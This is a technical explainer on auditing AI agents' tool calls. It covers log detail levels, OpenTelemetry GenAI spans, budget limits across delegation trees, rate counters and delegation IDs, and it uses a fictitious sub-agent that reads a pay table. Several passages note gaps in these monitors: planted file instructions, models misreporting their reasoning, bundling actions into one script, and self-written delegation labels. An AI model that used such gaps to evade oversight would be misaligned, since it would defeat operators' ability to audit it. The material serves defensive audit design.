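Some software refuses calls without recording them. AGA normally signs a DENIED receipt when it refuses a call, but version 3.6.2 issued no receipt for certain malformed calls, including one whose tool name was a number. It also returned an error without a receipt for messages of about 8.4 million characters or more. An honest agent would seldom send either, but an attacker testing the gateway for weaknesses might send both, and a security team would want to see those attempts.

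### How much content to keep

The least detailed useful record holds only metadata, including the decision and the outcome. The recorder has to copy the name of the resource into this metadata, because a file's path is usually an argument of the call and so part of the payload. A recorder that stripped out all arguments would log `read_file` 19 times in the sales run, and a reader could not tell the pay table from the 18 sales files.

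Metadata can also reveal more than its designers intended. In AGA 3.6.2, the reason given for a refusal could include the path the agent had asked for, and any local user of the machine could read it. A metadata log is sensitive if the file names in it contain the names of customers or patients.

The next level adds a hash of the arguments and results, which an auditor can compare with the hash of a document. If today's pay table has the same hash as the one the sub-agent received, the auditor knows what the sub-agent saw. If someone has updated the table and nobody kept the old version, the auditor learns only that the sub-agent saw different content. The recorder must also turn identical content into identical bytes, or matching documents will have different hashes. The Flight Recorder uses a strict binary format for this.

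Hashing a short value does little to hide it, because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. An ordinary laptop can do this in about a second for the roughly 180,000 whole-pound salaries between £20,000 and £200,000. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers in their records. Computing a keyed hash requires a secret key, so someone who has only the log cannot test guesses. Keyed hashes would also suit short tool-call arguments.

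With a full payload, an auditor can check things that a hash doesn't reveal, such as whether the company-wide post contained any salaries. But storing the payload creates a second copy of whatever the agent handled. Shah and Kathrotia would put tool arguments and transcripts in an encrypted or access-controlled store, and leave only hashes and pointers in the main log. The Flight Recorder similarly keeps a small, fixed-size record of each event and encrypts the full content separately, with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand would get three keys and could not read the full content of the other events.

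This arrangement works only if the operator hands over the right keys. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can derive the key to every event in it. If the operator loses the store of encrypted content, the hashes will still show that the content existed, but nobody will be able to recover it.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it from their records. They argue that reasoning varies between providers and model versions, that storing it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. The Flight Recorder stores the proposed action instead.

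The contractual objection is decisive wherever it applies. The objection about variation is weaker for an investigation of a single run, because a person can read one run without the stable format that a program needs to compare thousands. As for privacy, reasoning about the pay table could easily repeat salaries from it, so that reasoning would need at least as much protection as the payload.

The best argument for keeping a sub-agent's reasoning is that it might help explain why the sub-agent made a call, which the other fields show poorly. Suppose that before the sub-agent read the pay table, its reasoning mentioned that "the eastern region file asks for staff costs". The auditor can open that file and check whether it does.

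If the file contains no such request, the auditor has learned that the reasoning is unreliable. Shah and Kathrotia's warning that models may misreport why they acted applies here too, so an auditor should use reasoning to find evidence, not as evidence. Their design keeps a hash and a pointer for each full transcript and puts the text in a restricted store. The same approach would suit reasoning when the provider supplies it. Investigators could read it after an incident, and auditors would leave it unopened during routine audits. Neither research team tested whether access to reasoning improves an auditor's conclusions.

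### What OpenTelemetry defines

Organisations that already monitor their software may not want a separate recorder for agents. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report on their own operation. A span is a timed record of one operation with named attributes, and linked spans make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise the attribute names so that one company's software can interpret spans from another's.

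OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for describing agents, tool calls and token use. An agent's attributes include its ID, name, version and description. A tool call's attributes include the tool's name and type, and the call's ID, arguments and result. The result attribute applies only if the tool ran successfully. The token attributes include totals for input and output, plus separate counts for input written to a cache, input read from a cache and output used for reasoning. The input total should include both cache counts, and the output total should include the reasoning count, so an auditor who added all five numbers would count some tokens twice.

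OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it, and each includes an error type if the operation fails. An operator can therefore give each run of a sub-agent its own span, whether the sub-agent is a remote service or part of the same program. Recording the model's instructions and messages is opt-in, with a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. If an operator also leaves out the arguments of tool calls, a span for a general tool such as `read_file` will not show that the sub-agent read the pay table.

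OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* separates proposed tool calls from executed ones. It has one span for a call to the model, which may produce a request to use a tool, and another for executing the tool. But its attribute list has nothing for policy decisions, human approvals or delegations. If a gateway refused the company-wide post, there would probably be no span for the tool, and the only sign of the attempt would be in the model's output messages, which are recorded only if the operator opts in. Operators can add their own attributes, but other companies' software will not be able to interpret them.

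In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, a checker that used OpenTelemetry-style spans detected 28 of the 120 runs with planted faults and wrongly flagged 42 of 120 harmless runs, mainly because the spans lacked lasting records of approvals. A checker that used only a log of tool calls detected 20 of the faulty runs and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test was harsh on both formats because many of the faults occurred in places that neither was designed to record.

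The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. Names and fields were already changing before the move. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider, so a search for the new name would miss older records. A delegation that requires OpenTelemetry spans should therefore state the version and list the decision, approval and delegation fields separately.

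### The pay-table read at two levels of detail

The first record below holds metadata only, which is all that the sales delegation requires for reads. The format and values are fictitious.

```
{
  "event": 17,
  "time": "2026-01-13T10:07:04Z",
  "delegation": "sales-q4-summary",
  "sub_agent": "sales-summariser",
  "tool": "read_file",
  "resource": "finance/staff-pay.xlsx",
  "decision": "allowed",
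  "execution": "completed"
}
```

An auditor can conclude from this record that the sub-agent read the pay table at 10:07 and that the policy allowed it. That is enough reason to ask the user about it. The record does not show whether the sub-agent read the whole file or one sheet, or whose pay it saw. The auditor could open the pay table to see the most the sub-agent might have seen, provided nobody has changed the file since.

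The second record describes the same read with all eight fields and the full payload.

```
{
  "event": 17,
  "time": "2026-01-13T10:07:04Z",
  "sub_agent": "sales-summariser",

  "intent": {
    "tool": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "finance/staff-pay.xlsx",
                   "sheet": "Sales team" }
  },
  "policy_evaluation": {
    "rule": "read finance folder",
    "verdict": "allow",
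    "policy_version": 3
  },
  "human_approval": null,           // the policy did not require one
  "execution": {
    "tool": "read_file",
    "parameters": { "path": "finance/staff-pay.xlsx",
                    "sheet": "Sales team" },
    "status": "completed"
  },
  "effects": {
    "changed": [],                  // reading leaves the file as it was
    "returned": {
      "columns": ["name", "salary", "commission"],
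      "rows": [ ["A. Moss", 41200, 6300] ]    // and 13 more
    }
  },
  "context_provenance": {
    "environment": "live",
    "sources": [                    // and 11 more files
      { "file": "finance/q4-east.xlsx", "hash": "71be..." }
    ]
  },
  "code_provenance": { "agent": "b81a...", "read_file": "c40d..." },
  "delegation_provenance": {
    "delegation": "sales-q4-summary",
    "requested_by": "sales agent",
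    "scope": "read finance folder"
  }
}
```

The auditor now knows that the sub-agent asked for one sheet and received the names, salaries and commissions of 14 people. The delegation also requires a copy of each chat message, so the auditor can search the company-wide post for those figures. A search for "41200" would find an exact salary but miss "about 41k" or an average for the team.

The auditor can look for an explanation in the listed sources. Suppose the hash of the eastern region's file matches the one in the record. If the file contains the note "commission rates are in staff-pay.xlsx", the sub-agent had an innocent reason to open the pay table. If it contains an instruction to collect salaries and share them with everyone, the auditor has probably found an attack. Neither finding would be conclusive, because the sub-agent had read 11 other files by then and the record does not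 show which files influenced it.

The second record also puts 14 people's salaries in the log, so anyone who can read the payload needs the clearance required to read the pay table. A version that kept the column names and row count but not the rows would still show that the sub-agent had received 14 salaries. The auditor would need the original table only to check whether any of the salaries appeared in the post.

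## Tool-call counts and resource use

An auditor could read all 26 event records from the sales run, but an organisation that runs thousands of sub-agents a day needs a quicker way to decide which runs to read. Totals help with this, and most limits on agents apply to totals, such as 40 calls or 200,000 tokens.

Tool-call totals are more useful when each permission is counted separately. The 26 calls were 19 reads, six searches and one post. A run with one read, six searches and 19 posts would have the same overall total, but a manager would want to know why a sales summary took 19 posts.

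Tokens are harder to divide among permissions. A language model processes its working memory again at every step, so a file keeps adding to the token count long after the sub-agent has read it. If the pay table is 1,000 tokens long and arrives with the 17th call, the model processes it before each of the nine later calls and again to write its final reply, which adds 10,000 tokens to the run. A recorder that assigned each step's tokens to the permission used in that step would assign most of these to the wrong permission. A token total is therefore more reliable for a whole delegation than for one permission.

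### What an unusual value can indicate

Every quantity in this table can look alarming for a harmless reason.

| Quantity | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per tool | High: a loop, or copying in bulk. Low: the sub-agent guessed instead of looking things up | The task covered many files, or one file held everything |
| Refusals | High or sudden: a search for a way around the rules. None at all: the gateway is not checking | Someone tightened the policy that morning, or the sub-agent never needed anything forbidden |
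| Retries | High: a loop, or the same message posted several times | The network was unreliable |
| Tokens | Sudden rise: the sub-agent read something large and unrelated. Low: it skipped the reading | One sales file was very long, or the others were short |
| Money | High: use of a paid service that the task did not need. Low: the charges went to another account | The provider changed its prices |
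| Computing time | High or sudden: a script is doing other work | The spreadsheet was large |
| Bytes sent | High or sudden: data is leaving the organisation | The report included images |
| Records read | High: extraction of a whole database. Low: a summary based on a small sample | The search tool returns 500 records by default, or few records matched |
| Sub-agents created | High: runaway delegation, or an attempt to get around limits on each agent | The task divided naturally into 12 regions |
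| Elapsed time | High: the sub-agent is stuck. Low: it left out some of the work | It was waiting for a person's approval, or the results were already in a cache |

Zuplo, a company that sells gateways, describes a case in which harmless activity produced a very high request count. In about two minutes, a user's mostly read-only conversation with Claude reached GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour. The agent was listing files and reading issues, which a developer might do over a couple of hours. Each tool call caused one or more requests to GitHub, so the number of tool calls could have been well below 5,000.

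Loops are a common cause of high totals in reported problems. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 110 reports about agent costs from public software projects, including 63 confirmed cases of overspending. He attributed 27 of the 110 to retry loops and 11 to parent agents whose sub-agents collectively overspent. In one report, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in how the program condensed its working memory. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so his collection can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. The figures of 27 and 11 are rough, because a second person who sorted the reports by cause agreed with him only moderately.

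### Adding up a tree of delegations

A sub-agent's calls do not appear in its parent's own count. To find everything that happened under a delegation, an auditor adds the delegation's own use to the totals of its children. If u(d) is the use by the agent that holds delegation d, the total is:

T(d) = u(d) + Σ T(c), summed over every child c of d.

Suppose the sales agent makes 9 calls itself, the sub-agent that writes the summary makes 26, and another that prepares charts makes 12. Neither sub-agent has sub-agents of its own, so the sales agent's total is 9 + 26 + 12 = 47. Counting only the sales agent's own calls would capture less than a fifth of that total.

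Adding up the sub-agents' figures gives the correct total for calls, tokens, money and computing time, but not for elapsed time. Two sub-agents that start together and run for 11 and 8 minutes finish in 11 minutes. The sum can also overstate how many different records the sub-agents saw. If both read the same 500 customer records, the total is 1,000 reads but only 500 customers.

Delegations do not always form a tree. Two branches may use the same specialist, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. If both sub-agents in the sales example share a reviewer that makes 5 calls, the true total is 52, but counting the reviewer's calls in each branch gives 57. The auditor has to count each call once, by its ID.

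*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires a parent agent's own use plus its children's budgets to stay within the parent's budget. Software can check this before any agent starts. A sub-agent that fails and restarts continues to draw on the same budget.

Suppose the user allows 70 calls in all. The sales agent could keep 10, give 40 to the summary sub-agent and give 20 to the chart sub-agent. If it kept 10 but gave each sub-agent 40, the three agents could make 90 calls without any of them exceeding its own limit.

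A rule that a sub-agent's limit may not exceed its parent's does not stop several sub-agents from exceeding the parent's limit together. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, a token can authorise up to 50 cents of spending, but the software that verifies the token does not track what the agent has already spent. A parent with a 50-cent limit could give two sub-agents limits of 50 cents each. The protocol can record the actual cost afterwards for an audit, but leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents.

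### Splitting a budget or sharing a pool

The 10/40/20 split is safe but inflexible. In the sales run, the three agents leave 23 of their 70 calls unused. If the chart sub-agent had needed 25 calls, it would have had to stop at 20, although the summary sub-agent had 14 to spare. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) suggests holding back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the budget, and returning each sub-agent's unused budget when it finishes. The returned calls would help the chart sub-agent only if the summary sub-agent finished first.

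With a shared pool of 70 calls, the chart sub-agent could make its 25 calls and the total would be 60. But two sub-agents may try to use the last call at the same moment. Both read that one call remains, make a call, and write back zero. The agents have made 71 calls, yet the stored count looks correct. An auditor would find the extra call only by counting the event records.

Khan tested this kind of race with three sub-agents that each made one call to a language model, and ran each arrangement 30 times. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent).

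| Arrangement | Limit | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared pool with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded its usage afterwards, so all three saw the full 60 units. A lock lets only one sub-agent change the balance at a time. The locked version also reserved 31 units before each call, a cautious estimate of what the call would use. The first reservation left 29 units, too few for a second. Splitting the same 60 units gave each sub-agent 20, so none could start.

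Khan wrote the faulty program to reproduce the problem, and his settings made the 30 runs nearly identical, so the test shows how the race can happen but not how often it happens in practice. The locked version also left usable capacity idle. Two calls would have used 46 of the pool's 60 units, but the program refused the other two sub-agents before the first call returned its 8 unused units. Letting a refused sub-agent wait and try again would have fixed this.

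Locks don't always keep agents within a shared budget when the agents run on different machines. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, one each for sub-agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software treats A as having failed and makes A's share of the budget available again. B uses that share to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three.

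Zhu and Wang argue that no waiting time makes the refund safe, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same from outside. In their design, the unit stays charged until the payment service confirms that the payment either succeeded or failed and can no longer go through. If no confirmation comes, the unit is permanently lost. They checked the design with formal models and simulated crashes, but not in a working business. Such strictness is probably worth the lost budget for payments, but would rarely be worth it for file reads, which do little harm when repeated.

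### Limits that take effect late

A gateway can enforce a limit of 40 tool calls by refusing the 41st, but a token limit is less exact because software usually learns how many tokens a call used only when the call ends. Ye and Tan ran teams of three agents on 50 research topics. The three agents' budgets never totaled more than the team's budget, but one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. AWS documents a similar delay in its own gateway, which estimates input tokens before a call and records the actual total afterwards, so usage can temporarily exceed the limit.

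Reserving the highest likely cost avoids most of this delay. Khan's default method typically reserved four to six times what the calls cost, which matters most when several sub-agents hold reservations at once. The method is also unsafe for models that produce hidden reasoning, because providers charge for reasoning tokens that the caller's output limit may not cover.

Agents with a call limit still need a spending limit. When Khan used agent frameworks' built-in limits on steps or turns to control spending, the agents spent up to 14 times the intended amount.

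Evaluators can also credit a limit with savings it did not cause. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. The pair averaged 3,461 tokens per problem when it had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and prompts that reported the remaining budget. It averaged 34,606 when it had up to six rounds of revision but no token limit or budget information. The success rate was 52.9 per cent with limits and 60.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

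The token limit probably never stopped a run. The limited runs varied so little (a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens) that none of the 70 could have come close to 50,000. The reduction in token use must have come from the smaller number of rounds, the prompts, or both.

### Whose calls did the counter count?

AGA's gateway can limit how often agents call a tool. According to the documentation that Glama reproduces, version 3.6.2 kept one count per tool name, shared by all the gateway's clients. Suppose a sales sub-agent and a payroll sub-agent share a gateway that allows 30 file reads a minute. If the payroll sub-agent reads 29 files in a minute, the sales sub-agent can read only one. An auditor who saw the gateway refuse the sales sub-agent's second read might wrongly conclude that this sub-agent had been reading too fast.

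Refused calls could also count toward the rate limit. When the policy listed which tools agents could use, the gateway checked the rate limit before the file path. In a test with a limit of two calls a minute, the gateway refused two reads outside the permitted folder. It then refused a third read, inside the folder, because the first two calls had reached the limit, even though neither had run the tool.

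Counting refused calls can be useful because it slows down an agent searching for a way in. But if all agents share one count, that agent can also block the others. It would be better to keep separate counts of attempts and completed calls for each delegation, and to record which rule caused each refusal.

Restarting the gateway also reset its counts. Version 3.6.5 introduced "per-proxy rate limits", but a per-gateway count would still combine all the delegations that share the gateway.

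Other products count calls by different units. Tyk's gateway keeps a separate count for each tool and each agent's key, which comes closer to a count per delegation if every sub-agent has its own key. If a parent shared its key with its sub-agents, they would all share one count. In Splunk's *Beta feature*, each server in a group keeps its own count, so an agent whose calls went to three servers might make three times the permitted number. An auditor needs to know which agents, servers and period a count covers before using it as evidence about a sub-agent.

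### Permission utilisation

Permission utilisation is the number of permissions used divided by the number granted. As before, P(d) is the set of permissions in delegation d. If used(d) is the set of those that the agent or its descendants used, then:

U(d) = |used(d)| / |P(d)|

Including descendants matters because a parent may hold a permission only to pass it on. The sales agent might never search the customer database itself, but its sub-agent does.

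Low utilisation suggests that a delegation is too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that often build and test software), which found that 99.8 per cent had more access than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, but people often give agents access through the same systems.

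The ratio depends on what counts as one permission. The summary sub-agent used all three of its permissions, so its utilisation was 100 per cent. If the finance folder contains 200 files and access to each counts as a separate permission, the sub-agent used 19 of its 200 read permissions, or 9.5 per cent. The second figure better indicates that the user could have granted less access. Comparisons between delegations make sense only if they use the same unit for both.

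High utilisation is not always good, either, because the ratio compares what an agent used with what it had, regardless of what it needed. Without the pay table, the sub-agent would have read 18 of the 200 files, or 9 per cent, so the questionable read raised its utilisation.

An agent's choice of tools can hide excess access in the same way. If a sub-agent reads a file with a tool that can also edit it, the permission to edit will look necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 language models in 544 scenarios, in which six models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

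To judge whether a sub-agent needed the permissions it was granted, an auditor has to compare them with the task. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes AuthBench, a benchmark in which models try to identify the smallest set of permissions for a task. An auditor could use such a list as the standard for the comparison if a person had checked it.

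Rarely used but necessary permissions distort the ratio in the other direction. Suppose a sub-agent prepares a weekly report with five permissions, one of which it needs only for the year-end accounts. Its utilisation is 80 per cent in 51 weeks and 100 per cent in one. An administrator who looked at three months of data might remove the fifth permission, and the year-end report would fail. Permissions for emergencies, such as restoring a backup, could go unused for years.

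Administrators should measure utilisation over at least one full cycle of the work, and ask about unused permissions before deleting them. They could also grant rare permissions only when a task calls for them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is practical for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions it needs when assigning the work. A permission needed only at year-end would then be left out of 51 of the 52 weekly grants, and utilisation could be 100 per cent every week.

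### What counts cannot show

A single tool call can do all the harm, so no sensible limit on the number of calls would have stopped the company-wide post. Byte totals are no better at detecting small disclosures, because 14 names and salaries fit in about 300 bytes, far less than an ordinary chart image.

Separate limits for serious actions would help. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget with six limits, which include the cost of computing, the number of irreversible effects and the sensitivity of the data. If the sub-agent had been allowed no irreversible effects, it could not have posted to the whole company without a new grant. But someone has to decide which actions are irreversible. If every chat message counted as irreversible, the limit would also block the post to the sales team.

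One call can also contain many actions. If the sub-agent could run code, it could write a script that opened all 200 finance files and posted to 20 channels, and a gateway would count one call. A limit on calls encourages this, even when the sub-agent isn't trying to hide anything. If it knows it has three calls left, as it would with Ye and Tan's prompts, it has a good reason to combine the remaining work into a script.

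An operator can count the separate actions only where they take effect. The file server can count the files opened, the chat service can count the messages, and the environment that runs the script can count its network connections. But those systems may record all 220 actions under a single service account, with nothing to connect them to the sales delegation.

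## Linking each measurement to the delegation it belongs to

When agents share a service account, it is unclear which agent acted. But even a log that correctly identifies the agent every time may not show which delegation the agent was using.

Suppose the head of finance gives the sales sub-agent a second job on the same morning, to check last quarter's commissions. Both delegations allow it to read the finance folder. At 10:07 it opens the pay table, which is expected for the commission check but is one of the two calls a manager would ask about if it were made for the sales summary. A record of only the time, sub-agent, tool and file would be accurate but identical in both cases. The sample records in the sales example avoid this problem because they include a field for the delegation, but many log formats don't.

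### Six events and two delegations

Mishra and Sharad illustrate the problem with six events from one agent that holds two delegations, d₁ and d₂, at once. The agent works in Drive (files), Slack (chat) and Confluence (shared pages), and its calls fall into two traces, A and B.

| Event | Action | Trace | One possible division | Another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read in Drive | A | d₁ | d₁ |
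| e₂ | Read in Slack | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₃ | Read in Drive | A | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₄ | Read in Confluence | B | d₂ | **d₁** |
| e₅ | Post in Slack | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₆ | Write in Drive | A | d₁ | d₁ |

The paper offers two ways to divide these events, with d₁ covering either everything in trace A or everything in Drive. Mishra and Sharad present these as different answers that fit the same log, but they are the same division because trace A contains exactly the three Drive events. The last column of the table corrects this with a division in which d₁ also covers the Confluence read, which would produce the same log.

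The repaired example also shows why the division matters. If the Confluence page was confidential, an auditor would investigate the first division as a possible leak, because one delegation reads the page and then posts to Slack. In the other division, separate delegations read the page and post to Slack. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide six events between two delegations, or 62 if each delegation must have at least one event.

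### The general result

Mishra and Sharad prove that if nothing in a log encodes which delegation each event belongs to, the log always fits more than one answer. They use these symbols:

- E is the set of recorded events, and D is the set of delegations.
- R_causal ⊆ E × E holds the links between events that caused one another.
- attr gives each event's recorded attributes, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time.
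- R_auth ⊆ D × E is the true assignment. The pair (d, e) is in R_auth if event e happened under delegation d.

An auditor sees only part of this:

F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

The proposition is that F gives the same result for two different assignments, R_auth ≠ R′_auth. The auditor therefore cannot determine the true assignment from the log, which makes the assignment "non-identifiable".

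For the proof, take any log with at least two events and let D = {d₁, d₂}. Choose two different subsets, S and S′, each containing some but not all of the events. Let R_auth put the events in S under d₁ and the rest under d₂, and let R′_auth do the same with S′. The assignments differ because S and S′ differ, but F leaves out the assignment, so both give (E, R_causal, attr). For example, with two events, choosing S = {e₁} and S′ = {e₂} swaps the delegations.

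The proof is short because it assumes that no recorded attribute encodes delegation membership, which is a stronger condition than having no field called "delegation". If an organisation issued a separate access token for each delegation and logged the token's ID, the assumption would be false and an auditor could sort the events correctly.

The proof also allows every possible division, while real delegations rule some out. If permissions were enforced correctly and d₂ either did not include posting in Slack or had expired before e₅, the post must have happened under d₁. In the sales example, the commission check might not allow posting, which would tie the company-wide post to the sales summary. The pay-table read would remain ambiguous because both delegations allow it. The proposition shows that such logs cannot guarantee a correct answer, but not how often an investigator would get it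 wrong.

### Why a trace is the wrong unit

Many organisations already collect traces, but a trace may not correspond to exactly one delegation. Engineers developed tracing to follow a request through many services. Each service passes an ID to the services it calls, so the trace shows which call caused which, but authority can spread along a different path.

One delegation can produce several unconnected traces, because parallel searches, delayed retries and helpers may each start a new one. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent that makes five calls across a document editor and a chat tool. Each call has its own trace. Grouping the calls by trace gives five tasks, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by time gives one.

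One trace can also contain several delegations. When the sales agent starts the summary sub-agent and the chart sub-agent, a tracing system may link all their calls to the user's original request, but each sub-agent has its own delegation. An auditor who treated the trace as a single delegation could not tell whose permissions covered the pay table.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample audit record for a call between agents. The record uses the span ID of the calling task to represent the delegation chain. It also names both agents and lists the authorisation scopes, which is more than many logs contain. But the chain breaks wherever software does not pass on the span ID, and the scopes do not identify a grant because two grants can have the same scopes.

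### Delegation IDs and lineage

Mishra and Sharad address this by recording the delegation when the tool call happens. Their gateway issues an ID for each delegation and binds it to the time of issue and to an authenticated principal, the person or service that granted the authority. It then adds the ID to the record of every tool call made under that delegation.

When an agent delegates part of its work, the new delegation gets its own ID and a link to its parent. The links form the lineage. In the sales example, with the commission check added, the gateway might hold these fictitious entries:

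| Delegation | Parent | Agent | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sales-q4` | None (granted by the user) | Sales agent | 9 |
| `sales-q4-summary` | `sales-q4` | Summary sub-agent | 26 |
| `sales-q4-charts` | `sales-q4` | Chart sub-agent | 12 |
| `commissions-q4` | None (granted by the head of finance) | Summary sub-agent | 31 |

To find everything that followed from the user's grant, an auditor collects the events under `sales-q4` and all its descendants:

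E*(d) = { e : (d′, e) ∈ R_auth for some d′ in {d} ∪ Descendants(d) }

This gives the same 47 calls as the earlier total. It leaves out the 31 calls for the commission check, although the same sub-agent made them.

One missing parent link can prevent an auditor from tracing a whole branch of delegations back to the user. Nian and colleagues propose measuring attribution completeness, the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. If the chart delegation had lost its link to `sales-q4`, an auditor could trace only 35 of the 47 calls back to the user, an attribution completeness of 74 per cent. Mishra and Sharad's format makes the parent ID optional to accommodate delegations that come directly from a person, but an operator should require it for every other delegation.

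A single parent field also makes shared agents hard to record. The reviewer in the earlier example works for both the summary and the chart sub-agents, so its delegation would need two parents. Mishra and Sharad's general definition allows this, but their record format has room for only one. The simplest solution is to give the reviewer two delegations, one from each sub-agent, so that each review has a single line of authority. Some systems support several parents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid. An auditor would still need to know which path a particular call relied on.

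Lineage shows where authority came from but not who made each decision. *SARC* requires every trace entry to name the principal, the agent that planned the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, the authority and the constraints that the system evaluated. Recording the planner separately would matter if the sales agent had told the summary sub-agent to read the pay table, because the sub-agent would have made the call but an investigator should start with the sales agent.

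### Common verbs and explicit gaps

A delegation ID links records from different tools, but those tools may use different names for the same kind of action. Mishra and Sharad's gateway translates tool operations into a small set of verbs, chiefly read, write, share and invoke. For example, `download` and `readFile` become "read", `commit` and `edit` become "write", and creating a link to a file becomes "share". An auditor can then find what was shared under a delegation without learning every tool's operation names.

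The gateway translates operations into verbs by fixed rules, using the operation's name and the type of resource but not the payload. This makes the translation predictable and avoids copying sensitive content, but the verbs are coarse. For example, posting to the sales team's channel and posting to the whole company are both "share". An optional field can give the scope of the audience. One version of the paper's list of values for this field distinguishes a team from an organisation, but the version in the appendix does not, so an operator using it would record both posts as going to the organisation.

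When the gateway cannot identify a call's delegation, it also marks the call "unbound" or "unknown". An empty field could mean either that an employee opened the pay table personally, without any delegation, or that an agent opened it and some software dropped the ID. With an explicit marker, an auditor can count the unidentified calls and look for the fault.

The gateway still needs a way to identify which delegation a call belongs to. If the sales sub-agent works on both jobs in one process and sends all its calls over one connection, the gateway can reject an ID that belongs to somebody else, but it cannot determine whether the sub-agent chose the right one of its own two valid delegations. Mishra and Sharad suggest flagging any ID that appears with more than one principal, which would not help if the same person had granted both delegations.

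They also bind each ID to a session, which solves the problem if the agent runs each delegation in a separate session with separate credentials. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes an authorisation system that stores delegations as links in a graph and checks every action against the authority an agent has inherited. When a system like this authorises a call, it could also record the ID of the delegation that permits it. If two delegations permit the same call, as with the pay table, the agent would still have to present one of them.

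### Session IDs and free-text labels

Most agent software already creates session or task IDs, but Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why these are not enough to link a measurement to its delegation. Sub-agents in different environments start separate sessions, so one delegation is split across several of them. Retries can also start new sessions under the same delegation. Finally, a flat session ID does not show that one delegation came from another.

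An operator could fix all three by keeping a table that maps each session to a delegation and each delegation to its parent. But someone would have to fill in the table during the run, and the result would be a register of delegations with session IDs attached.

A free-text label called `delegation_id` seems closer to the remedy but is not enough on its own. OpenTelemetry can already carry such a label from one service to the next, and Mishra and Sharad accept this as a way of transporting the ID. But no rule determines who may create an ID or reuse an old one, and nothing connects the ID to an authenticated person. An agent could write `commissions-q4` beside its reading of the pay table, by mistake or to make the reading look legitimate. The label also has no agreed link to a parent and no agreed value for "unknown".

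A label is enough for a developer who wants to find out why a trusted agent was slow, but in an investigation into whether an agent misused its authority, a label that the agent wrote itself is weak evidence.

### The reconstruction experiment

Mishra and Sharad tested how well an investigator could group events by delegation without a delegation ID. They generated synthetic activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and ran each of three workflows 3,000 times. In the first, an agent read from several tools in parallel and then combined the results. The second involved sub-agents and further delegation, and the third involved retries and backtracking. Between 60 and 80 per cent of events had a trace ID, depending on the tool.

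The paper compared three baselines. The trace-only method grouped events by trace, and used session or task IDs where the trace ID was missing. The time-window method grouped events that happened close together, using whichever window of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes worked best. The hybrid method started from traces and sessions and merged them by time, user, agent and tool. The paper describes the hybrid method as close to current practice in security monitoring.

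Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method found. The table gives the median, with the 5th percentile in brackets to show how the method did on its hardest cases. The paper defines ambiguity as the number of groupings that fit the recorded data, so a value of 1 means no ambiguity.

| Measure and method | Parallel reads | Sub-agents | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, trace only | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.50) | 0.04 (0.03) |
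| Recall, time window | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) | 1 (0.68) |
| Recall, hybrid | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Median ambiguity, trace only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median ambiguity, time window | 169 | 10,856 | 130 |
| Median ambiguity, hybrid | 1,543 | 107,718 | 1,107 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which conflicts in places with the paper's text. The table lists both the ambiguity of 10,856 and the recall of 0.79 under the time-window method, but the text attributes the ambiguity to the trace-only method and the recall to the hybrid method. The discrepancy in recall affects the conclusion, because Mishra and Sharad argue from the 0.79 that even the strongest baseline is unreliable in difficult cases. If the table is right, the hybrid method found every event for at least 95 per cent of delegations in all three workflows.

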